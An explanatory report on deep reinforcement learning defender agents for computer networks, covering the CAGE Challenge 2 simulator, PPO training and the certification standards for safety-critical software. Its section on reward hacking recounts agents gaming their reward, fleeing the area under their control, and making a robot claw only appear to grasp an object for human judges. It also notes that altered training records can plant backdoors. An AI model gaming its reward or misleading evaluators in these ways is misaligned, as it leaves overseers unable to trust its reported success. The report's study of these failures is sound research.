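# Deep reinforcement learning in safety-critical systems: certification, autonomous network defence and backdoors

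## What is a network defender trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, the program shifts towards actions that bring in more reward. Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) uses a neural network, a large adjustable mathematical function, to pick the actions. The method became known for playing video games. Engineers would now like to use it where mistakes have more serious consequences, such as in defending computer networks.

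A defender agent is a deep RL program that protects a computer network. It reads alerts from the machines on the network and responds without waiting for a person, for instance by wiping an infected machine or by setting up a fake service to waste an intruder's time. Ordinary intrusion detection software only raises an alarm. The field has no agreed definition of autonomous cyber defence, as CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense* acknowledges, but at a minimum such agents would take over some of the work of human defenders.

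### Why train one at all

The usual first argument for automating network defence is speed. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), the report of a NATO research group that met in Prague in 2017, argues for agents that react far faster than people can, before hostile software does major damage. Foley and Highnam (2022), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, cite an industry estimate that attackers in 2020 spent a median of 24 days inside a network before anyone noticed. That figure only partly supports the argument, because it measures slow detection, and even a fast agent can't respond to an intrusion that hasn't been detected.

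There is also a growing worldwide shortage of security expertise (Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap, *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence*, 2025). The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash warned in *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) that human defenders would soon be unable to keep up with AI-driven attacks, though it has an interest in the matter because it led the main British programme.

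The more technical argument concerns sequences of decisions. Restoring a server from a clean copy removes the intruder but interrupts the service. Waiting to confirm an alert avoids needless interruptions but may let the intruder go deeper. Vyas and colleagues distinguish single-step responses, which consider only the immediate outcome, from sequential ones, which weigh what happens later. A fixed rule such as "restore any machine with an alert" is single-step. Somebody could write a longer set of rules, but Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that explicit models of attackers need constant updating as attackers change, whereas deep RL can learn a strategy from interaction alone. This argument is incomplete, because the interaction takes place in a simulator and somebody had to write the simulated attacker.

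### CAGE Challenge 2

Much of the published work on defender agents uses the same small simulated network, CAGE Challenge 2. CAGE stands for Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation, where a "gym" is a simulator in which an agent can practise. It comes from The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) reports that researchers had tested more than 30 methods on the challenge by 2024.

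The fullest account from the designers' side is by Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. The network supports a factory and has 13 hosts (machines) in three subnets:

- The user subnet has five hosts, User0 to User4, none of them critical.
- The enterprise subnet has three servers, Ent0 to Ent2, and the machine from which the defender works.
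- The operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs in order to run.

Firewalls separate the subnets, so an attacker has to work through them in turn. The attacker agent begins every episode with root access, meaning full administrator control, on User0. The defender can never remove it from there, so the task is to contain the intruder. To take another machine, the attacker finds the hosts on a subnet, scans one for open services, exploits a weakness to get in, and then escalates to root. Finally, it uses the Impact action on the operational server to disrupt the factory's work.

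Two scripted attackers do this in different ways. B-line starts with a map of the network and takes the shortest path to the operational server. The Alan Turing Institute's developer guide, available through Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus*, traces the route: from User1 or User2 to Ent1, or from User3 or User4 to Ent0, then on to Ent2 and the operational server. B-line never touches the three operational hosts. Meander starts without a map and wanders, trying to take every host in one subnet before it moves to the next. (A third script, Sleep, does nothing, and serves to check that the defender leaves a quiet network alone.)

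At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions. Two of them need no target: Sleep, which does nothing, and Monitor, which sweeps the whole network. The other 143 come from eleven types of action, each of which can be applied to any one of the 13 hosts. Analyse inspects a host closely. Remove evicts an attacker who has ordinary user access but fails against one with root. Restore works against both. The remaining eight types each set up a different kind of decoy, or fake service. The defender needs one step to deploy a decoy, and the attacker usually needs at least two to see through it.

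The reward is never positive. At each step the defender loses:

- 0.1 for each user or operational host on which the attacker has root, leaving out User0
- 1 for each enterprise or operational server on which the attacker has root
- 1 for using Restore
- 10 if the attacker is disrupting the operational server.

A perfect score is therefore zero. The penalties reflect the designers' judgement of what matters. One step of disruption carries the same penalty as ten restores, or as losing one workstation for a hundred steps. Bates and colleagues object that such weightings are potentially arbitrary and can push an agent towards worse strategies.

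### The decision problem, and what the defender cannot see

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, written (S, A, R, T, γ). S is the set of states, each a complete description of the situation: who controls each host, which decoys are running, and how far the attacker has got. A is the set of actions. R gives the reward. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next if the defender takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. T includes the scripted attacker's behaviour and the chance that an exploit fails. A defender trained against B-line has therefore learned to act well under the T that B-line produces, and a real intruder would produce a different T.

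The last symbol, γ (gamma), is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The return from a given step onwards is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Bates and colleagues set γ to 0.99, at which a penalty 50 steps further on still counts for about 61 per cent of its face value. A policy, π, is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, usually by giving each action a probability. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. (The public CAGE scores are plain sums of the rewards, without discounting.)

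In network defence, the agent does not see the state directly. Hammar and colleagues' formal model of CAGE Challenge 2 gives each machine one of five intrusion states: unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, compromised, or under root control. With 13 hosts, that allows up to 5¹³ combinations, about 1.2 billion, not counting decoys. The defender observes neither the intrusion states nor the attacker's last action. It receives a report of activity on each machine, which in their model is also affected by ordinary clients' traffic. Such a decision process is called partially observable (a POMDP), and its description must also include the set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state.

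In the simulator the observation is a string of 52 bits, four for each host. The developer guide lists five codes:

| Bits for one host | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0000 | no activity detected |
| 1000 | scan detected |
| 1011 | exploit detected in the previous turn |
| 0011 | exploit detected in an earlier turn |
| 0010 | the defender has used Remove here |

The last code is the same whether or not Remove worked, so the same bits can occur with the attacker gone or still in place. Alerts can also fail to appear, since most exploits have a 95 per cent chance of showing up.

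Under these conditions the best action can depend on everything the defender has seen and done so far. The standard approach is to keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state given that history. The computation needed to update a belief exactly grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so Hammar and colleagues approximate it with a sample of guessed states. A plain deep RL defender keeps no belief. Its neural network maps the 52 bits directly to an action, and its only memory is the information about the past that the codes contain, such as whether an exploit is new or old.

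### A few steps of one episode

The following example episode is worked out from the rules. B-line attacks through User1. Suppose every exploit succeeds, gives only ordinary user access at first, and sets off its alert.

| Step | Attacker | Defender | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds the hosts in the user subnet | Monitor | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | scans User1 | Monitor | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | exploits User1 | Monitor | 0 | 0 |
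| 4 | takes root on User1 | Monitor | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | scans Ent1 | Monitor | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 6 | exploits Ent1 | Monitor | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 7 | takes root on Ent1 | Analyse Ent1 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| 8 | finds the hosts in the enterprise subnet | Restore Ent1 | −1.1 | −2.5 |

At step 7, the bits for Ent1 have just changed to 1011, and this defender chooses Analyse to confirm the alert. It loses 0.1 for User1 and 1 for Ent1. If it had chosen Restore, it would have lost the same amount, 0.1 for User1 and 1 for the restore, but Ent1 would have been clean. The attacker would have had to break into Ent1 again at step 8, when the defender would have lost only 0.1, leaving the running total at −1.5 instead of −2.5. The two actions therefore have the same immediate reward, but with γ at 0.99, the return over steps 7 and 8 is about −1.2 for Restore and about −2.2 for Analyse.

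Remove carries no penalty, but it would have come too late here because, according to the guide, an escalation to root takes precedence over a Remove in the same step. Kiely and colleagues found that one of the strongest entries in the challenge relied on Analyse and Remove, which worked as long as the agent spotted the right host before the attacker escalated. Two other strong entries relied on decoys and scored about as well.

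If the defender had done nothing, B-line could have reached the operational server and begun its disruption at step 15. The defender would then have lost 13.1 points per step: 10 for the disruption, 3 for the three servers under root control and 0.1 for User1. Over the rest of a 100-step episode, its score would have fallen by about 1,127 points. The best entry against B-line averaged a total score between −11 and −12 over all 100 steps, a smaller loss than one such step.

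### How training turns experience into a policy

A defender agent learns rules such as "restore Ent1 when its bits are 1011" through training, rather than being programmed with them. The most common algorithm among the challenge entries was Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method, which trains two functions together. The actor is the policy, and it takes the 52 bits as input and outputs a probability for each of the 145 actions. The critic uses the same bits to predict the return from that point on, as a single number.

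PPO alternates between collecting experience and learning from it. During collection, the current policy plays episodes in the simulator. For each step, the training program records the observation, the action, the probability the actor gave that action, the critic's prediction, the reward and whether the episode ended. These records, typically a few thousand at a time, make up the experience store.

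The simulator then stops, and the program updates the actor and critic. For each record, it estimates the advantage of the action, which Foley and Highnam define as the value of that action minus the average value of what the policy would do in the same situation. At step 7 above, if the critic predicted a return of −2.2 and the recorded rewards after Restore added up to −1.2, the advantage is about +1. The program therefore adjusts the actor's weights to make Restore more probable on that observation. If the advantage is negative, it makes the action less probable. It also adjusts the critic's weights to bring its next prediction closer to the recorded result.

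PPO limits how far one round of updates can push the policy. Write ρ for the new probability of an action divided by the probability recorded in the store, and A for the advantage. The update then tries to increase the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, the value Bates and colleagues used, an action that had probability 0.10 and turned out well gains nothing further once its probability passes 0.12. The limit is there because the records come from the old policy and are a poor guide to one that behaves very differently. Bates and colleagues ran ten passes over each store in batches of 64 records. PPO then discards the store and collects a new one with the improved policy.

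Their training runs took 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 episodes of 100 steps each. Runs of that length are practical partly because of MiniCAGE, a stripped-down version of the simulator that runs about 950 times faster than the original when it handles 100 copies of the network in parallel. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024), which presents MiniCAGE, also lists bugs in the original simulator that affected rewards and alerts.

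Deep Q-networks (DQN), the other method that Bates and colleagues tested, kept up to 200,000 steps in a buffer and reused them, so a single record could influence many updates. Both methods compute updates only from the stored records, so a false reward changes the weights just as a true one would. Anyone who can alter some of the records can therefore alter the policy, and attackers use this to plant backdoors.

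A defender for this network can also be built without deep RL. The only challenge entry without a deep neural network was a tree search, which simulates possible futures before each move. It scored lowest and was too slow to finish the evaluation. Two years later, Hammar and colleagues built a better tree search that matched the best PPO defender with less than 15 seconds of search and no long training phase. However, while defending, their method needs a simulator and a diagram of which variables affect which. A trained policy needs neither after training and chooses each action almost immediately.

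### The public programmes

Governments have funded much of this work. The main programme in the United States is CASTLE (Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments), which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 2022) announced in October 2022. It aims to build a toolkit that creates realistic network environments and trains agents to defend them against persistent, skilled intruders. DARPA expected the programme to run for four years, according to MeriTalk's report at the time, *DARPA Seeks to Harness AI for Automated Cyber Assessments*. CASTLE funded the work of Hammar and colleagues, among others.

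It is unclear whether CASTLE is still running. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* lists it as running from 2022 to 2025. A participating researcher's page, *DARPA CASTLE*, gives the dates as "2023–Present" and describes a four-year grant of $6.89 million led by Vanderbilt University, which would take that part of the work into 2027.

The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), in which one group of contractors built defender agents and another tested them. ARCD, which has ended, produced more than 100 research projects, many of which reached early trials, according to GovConExec's *Frazer-Nash to Advance Cyber Situational Awareness Under New UK Defense Contract*. ARCD's successor, Autonomous Defensive Cyber, is a two-year contract that Frazer-Nash announced in July 2025 in *New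 contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research*, so it should run until about the middle of 2027.

The goals have changed. QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* describes ARCD as a search for military platforms and networks that defend and repair themselves. The new contract is for research into "cyber situational awareness" to support human users or future teams of humans and AI, which is a more modest goal, at least as stated.

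## What must be shown before a system may do safety-critical work?

A program that only advises a human operator needs less evidence behind it than one that acts alone, because the operator can catch some of its mistakes. The evidence needed also depends on how much harm those mistakes could do. A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Christine Berg of the European Commission called aviation "safety-critical by definition" at an event held by EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. In other fields it depends on the system. For example, software that sets drug doses is safety-critical, but software that prints patients' bills usually isn't.

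Certification is a formal decision that a product meets stated requirements and may go into use. A regulator, or a body it recognises, makes the decision, and the applicant must supply the evidence. In many industries the applicant presents this evidence as an assurance case, also called a safety case when it concerns safety. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives a common definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. A case for one factory therefore doesn't carry over to another without further argument.

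An assurance case starts from a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. For a defender agent in a factory, the main claim might be that the agent never interrupts the control server while the production line is running. The developer could support this by showing that the agent has no action that affects the server. Alternatively, the developer could show that the agent left the server alone in a million simulated episodes, but would then also have to argue that the simulation resembles the factory.

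### Requirements, code and coverage

The main standard for software in aircraft is DO-178C, which Europe publishes as ED-12C. It starts from the harm that a failure could do. Safety engineers work out the worst effect of losing or corrupting each function of the aircraft. That effect determines how often the function may fail and how rigorously the developer must build and test its software. For large aircraft, the three strictest levels are:

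| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable failures per flight hour | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | every decision, both ways |
| C | major: a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | every statement in the code |

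Levels D and E cover software whose failure has minor effects or none.

The standard also requires traceability. For example, if a warning must sound when the aircraft is close to the ground with its wheels up, the developer must be able to point to the code that does this and the tests that check it. Every piece of code must also trace back to a requirement, because code that doesn't might do something nobody asked for. Test coverage serves a similar purpose, because code that never ran during the tests is either untested or unnecessary.

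The failure rates in the table apply to aircraft functions, and DO-178C doesn't assign one to the software itself. Approval at Level A rests on the judgement that software built with this much care is good enough for a function that must almost never fail.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, works in a similar way. It covers safety functions, which put equipment into a safe state or keep it there when a particular hazard arises, such as a controller that closes the fuel valve when boiler pressure gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, level 1 allows between one dangerous failure every million hours and one every 100,000 hours. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between one every billion hours and one every 100 million hours.

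These numbers mainly concern hardware, which breaks at random. Software failures are systematic, meaning a design mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. IEC 61508 addresses them by specifying methods for developing and checking software, much as DO-178C does.

### How much can testing show?

Both standards ask for so much besides testing because testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large p could still be. The usual answer is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

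(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails in no more than about 1 per cent of trials. The same formula applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate.

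Establishing a bound of one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running in parallel, the test would still take about 340 years. A single failure raises the bound after n hours of testing from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test would have to be over 50% longer. If the developer then changes the system to fix the fault, strictly speaking the count restarts from zero, because the earlier hours belong to a different system.

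Testing can show that a system meets a less demanding target. For a major failure in an aircraft, the target is one failure in 100,000 hours. Showing this takes 300,000 hours of testing, which a hundred copies would complete in about four months.

Simulators help because they run faster than real time. A PPO defender for CAGE Challenge 2 can train on 25,000 episodes, and a developer could test the finished policy on another 25,000. If it completed all the test episodes without a failure, the bound on its failure rate would be about one in 8,300 episodes. Comparing that with the industrial figures requires an assumption about how much real time a step represents. At one minute per step, 25,000 episodes of 100 steps come to about 42,000 hours, and the bound is roughly seven failures in 100,000 hours, which is too weak even for the lowest safety integrity level.

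The calculation also assumes that the system meets the same kinds of situation in testing as in service, and in similar proportions. This is reasonable for a boiler valve, where the pressures depend on physics and on how people run the plant. But in network defence, an opponent chooses many of the situations. A clean record against the scripted attacker B-line puts a bound on failures against B-line only. An intruder who knows how the defender behaves will look for cases that the tests left out, and someone who plants a backdoor will pick a trigger that ordinary tests are unlikely to contain.

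### Aviation's rules for learned software

A neural network is still software, but it doesn't fit the assumptions behind DO-178C. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, has been working on the problem since 2019. Their presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrasts machine learning with conventional engineering, in which people design software so that others can understand and audit it, and source code traces back to requirements. People can't directly understand the design of a machine-learning model, and its details don't trace directly to what the system is supposed to do.

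A developer can trace the code for a defender agent's neural network to requirements, but that code only multiplies and adds. The decision to restore a server comes from thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Test coverage also means little, because a single observation makes the program run nearly all of its code.

The committee's planned standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is deliberately narrow. The draft of August 2025 covers only supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples labelled with the correct answers, and it does not allow the model to keep learning in service. A policy trained with PPO and then frozen would comply with that ban but would still fall outside the standard, because PPO does not train on observations labelled with the correct action. The draft also excludes information security and any function whose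 failure would be worse than major, the category described above as Level C.

SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish the first issue of the standard in June 2026 and to cover reinforcement learning in a second. By autumn 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the first issue as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. The page also lists a report on reinforcement learning considerations and gaps, due in June 2027. Since that report is meant to identify what the standard lacks, requirements for reinforcement learning will presumably take longer.

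EASA is further along, at least in its guidance, which divides AI into levels by how much the human does (EASA, 2026). At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it may take decisions or actions under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A defender agent that acts without waiting for a person would be Level 3 if this guidance applied to it.

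In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of its Concept Paper, which sets out its technical guidance. This issue is the first to cover reinforcement learning and Level 3, and comments on it closed on 12 August. EASA's formal rulemaking is narrower. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow "in the future".

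A second proposal will adapt this general framework to particular areas of aviation. As of September 2026, EASA had neither published it nor responded to comments on the first proposal, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* takes the position that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. That position leaves open what would demonstrate the safety of a policy learned by trial and error.

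### Industrial safety

For industry more generally, the main document so far is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has the same text. The report sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and that some forbid it.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. A single product can contain more than one class. The ordinary code libraries underneath a neural network may be Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

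A second scale describes what the AI is used for. The top level covers AI that makes automated decisions inside a safety-related system. At Usage Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the safety system must step in. At Usage Level D, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function so that the AI can't affect it. Existing safety methods are then sufficient for any class of AI, and the AI may keep learning while in use.

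TR 5469 contains little about reinforcement learning beyond warnings. It describes the danger of letting an agent explore by trial and error while connected to a hazardous process, and mentions software agents as well as robots. It doesn't explain how to certify the resulting policy.

A series of specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow the report. The first part contains requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, they cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI used to design safety functions. According to the British standards body BSI, they apply to all types of AI but go into detail only on machine learning in general. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, consists of examples and was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

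### A safety case for a learned policy

The most detailed method for reinforcement learning, AMLAS-RL, comes from academic researchers. It is based on AMLAS, a University of York method that takes a developer through six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces a piece of the safety case. AMLAS assumes a fixed dataset, which reinforcement learning doesn't have, so Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*.

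The largest change is at the data stage, where training, test and verification plans replace datasets. The developers write the first two, and a separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see. The usual questions about data become questions about the simulator, such as whether it behaves like the real world and covers the conditions the system will meet. The safety requirements change too. For an image classifier, a requirement can state how many errors of each kind are acceptable. An agent's single action is hard to judge as safe or unsafe on its own, so the requirements for an agent have to describe whole sequences of behaviour.

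Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The developers trained it for 500 episodes with everything placed at random, then ran 1,000 random trials and passed it to the verification team. That team ran 500 more random trials and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

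| | Requirement | Developers' test | Verification, random start | Verification, start near obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones (average steps) | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both random tests. When it started near the obstacle, it met the limit on collisions but failed the other two requirements. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should go back to the data stage and revise its plans. Random testing had missed the problem because it averaged the results from difficult starting positions with those from many easy ones.

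The example also shows how easy it is to read too much into test results. With 1,000 trials, a measured success rate of 60.2 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 57 and 63 per cent, so the developers' test didn't establish that the vehicle met the 60 per cent requirement. The 250 trials near the obstacle don't establish that it fell short either, since the true rate there could be as high as 64 per cent. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to every mission, and an average of 15.9 steps doesn't rule out many missions above 20. These problems arise even though a 60 per cent target is far easier to test than one failure in a billion hours.

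AMLAS-RL is therefore more useful as a guide to what a developer should ask, and in what order, than as a demonstration that a learned policy is safe. It has no legal force, and the vehicle in the example had no opponent. Where the tests fall short, a developer can also use a shield to limit what the policy can do, or try to prove properties of the policy by formal verification.

### Is network defence safety-critical?

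*Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025), a thesis that presents backdoors as a major obstacle to deployment, uses autonomous network defence as its main example of a safety-critical system. Some networks fit that description much better than others, so what must be shown depends on the network.

In an ordinary office, a bad defender might repeatedly wipe a healthy file server or let an intruder steal customer records. The organisation could lose data, money and a lot of working time, but anyone is unlikely to be injured. No authority has to certify the defender's decisions, and the organisation that buys it decides how much evidence to require. The organisation may hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but that standard covers how it manages information security and doesn't test whether a learned policy makes good decisions.

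A network that runs a chemical plant is different because its computers control physical equipment. The defender could do harm there by failing to stop an intruder, or by its own actions, such as restoring a control server while operators need it. The second danger exists only because the agent is allowed to act. CAGE Challenge 2 represents a factory, but its scoring can't distinguish a stopped production line from an injured worker.

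Plants usually have separate safety systems that shut the process down if control fails. Under TR 5469, a defender that can't reach or affect those systems is at Usage Level D, and one that can affect them indirectly is at Level C. An assessor certifying the plant's safety functions would then look mainly at the separation between the two networks. If the separation is good, the defender's policy may not need to be certified, though a mistake by the defender could still stop production. If the defender can restart or reconfigure the safety controllers, the safety case has to cover its policy.

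In a hospital, such separation is harder, because treatment depends on ordinary servers that hold test results and prescriptions. Regulators approve medical devices according to the medical purpose the manufacturer intends. A network defender has no medical purpose, so it normally falls outside that process, even if it can disconnect a machine that a ward relies on. Under the standard IEC 80001-1, hospitals should manage the risks of networks with medical devices on them, so they largely have to judge a defender themselves.

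The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of critical infrastructure such as water, gas or electricity supply. However, recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. A defender agent in a power station would therefore fall outside this category, although its mistakes could contribute to the same accidents.

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the closest thing to a certification route for the defender itself. Under it, laboratories evaluate security products against stated security requirements. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* describes a project to add guidance and requirements for AI, for which a working group has prepared a draft. Such an evaluation could establish that a defender has the security functions its maker describes, but not how often its decisions would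 put people at risk.

On most networks, a developer can deploy a defender agent without a certifier's approval. If backdoors delay deployment on an office network, it will be because buyers don't trust the agents or because insurers and security teams object. Certification could become an obstacle in plants and hospitals, but only if someone first takes responsibility for certifying the agent.

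## Which properties of deep reinforcement learning weaken the usual evidence?

Deep RL weakens all the evidence that an assessor responsible for a learned policy would look for under existing standards, such as requirements traced to code, checked training data and tests that resemble operating conditions. Vyas gives two reasons: a learned policy may behave unexpectedly outside its training conditions, and its opacity makes it hard to verify and certify. Other research points to five more. Some of these problems affect every neural network, while others come from learning by trial, error and reward.

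### The reward stands in for the requirement

In deep RL, the designer writes a reward function instead of the requirements a conventional engineer would write, and training finds whatever behaviour scores well on that function. The reward is usually a proxy for the real goal, which is reached too rarely or is too hard to define for an agent to learn from it directly. A policy can therefore earn a high return without doing what the designer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

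*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions. The best known dates from 2016, when researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and used the game's score, which also counts targets hit along the course, as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, and it didn't need to finish the race, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

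A rising return can mislead the people watching it. In 2019, researchers training agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II saw rewards go up and thought training was going to plan. When they looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI, a fairly good player, then took over their army.

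Human judgement has a similar weakness. In a 2017 experiment, people compared video clips of a robot claw to decide which came closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

A good score in deep reinforcement learning does not show that the system meets a requirement. Adding a penalty for unsafe behaviour does not fix this, because training maximises an average. Suppose the system loses 1,000 points for a collision and a risky shortcut causes one collision in 10,000 episodes. The expected loss is 0.1 points per episode, so the shortcut raises the average score if it gains more than that. For this reason the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects the idea that safety is just another term in the reward.

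Constrained reinforcement learning instead maximises the return subject to a limit on expected violations. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) applies this method to a simulated cleaning task with a deliberate gap between the proxy and the true reward, so the method's effect on that gap can be measured exactly. On a real system, however, designers can only set limits on violations they have thought of.

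Designers can at least avoid creating new gaps when they add bonuses for partial progress. A result from 1999 gives a safe form for such bonuses. Let φ(s) be any score for how promising state s is, and give the agent this bonus whenever it moves from s to s′:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

Each φ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If φ is zero at the end of the episode, only −φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't change where it started. The bonuses therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The rewards for hitting targets in CoastRunners don't have this form, so the agent kept gaining reward by circling back to the targets.

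Other kinds of machine learning also exploit gaps in their objectives. Dharna and colleagues describe an image-translation network that hid details of aerial photos in the maps it drew and later used them to reconstruct the photos. An RL agent has more opportunity to exploit such gaps because it can act on its surroundings and discover which actions increase its reward.

### No fixed dataset to audit

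In supervised learning, the training examples exist before training starts, and an auditor can check whether they are correct and cover the intended conditions. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA's guidance particularly emphasises representativeness and asks for measurable bounds on how well a model generalises. Standard generalisation bounds assume that the training examples come from one fixed distribution. In deep RL, the policy's actions determine what it observes next, so the distribution shifts each time the policy changes.

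Experimental evidence suggests that an auditor couldn't judge how good a policy will be from its training records alone, even if the developer saved all of them. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) paired an agent playing Atari video games with an identical network that learned from the same stream of data but never chose an action. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active agent. In about 12 games it greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the error grew as training went on. An active agent that overestimates an action will tend to try it and receive less reward than it predicted, which corrects the estimate, but a passive one gets no such correction.

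The focus then shifts to the simulator, as in the test plans that Imrie and colleagues use in place of datasets. But training can find and reinforce behaviour that exploits the simulator's mistakes. In a 2018 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, researchers trained a controller entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom. The controller learned to move in a way that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting fireballs, which would not have worked in the real game. Even if a simulator is accurate in ordinary situations, an agent can learn behaviour that fails outside it by finding unusual situations where the simulator is wrong.

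Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed record of past behaviour, so the auditor has a dataset to examine. However, the finished policy may choose actions that the record hardly covers.

### The same program can produce different policies

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In deep RL, it affects the network's initial weights and the random choices made during training. A small difference early on changes which actions the agent tries and so what it learns from, so two runs with different seeds can produce agents that behave very differently.

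Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the seed. On a task that involves swinging up a pendulum, about 30 per cent of the runs failed. To compare tasks, they measured the gap between a run near the bottom and a run near the top:

spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

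PPO's spread in performance throughout training averaged about 29 per cent over 21 tasks. This average excludes tasks on which even the good runs of some algorithm scored poorly. Over the last 100,000 steps, which are a better guide to the policy a developer would deploy, the spread was about 33 per cent. In the same study's supervised learning experiments, the spread never exceeded 5 per cent.

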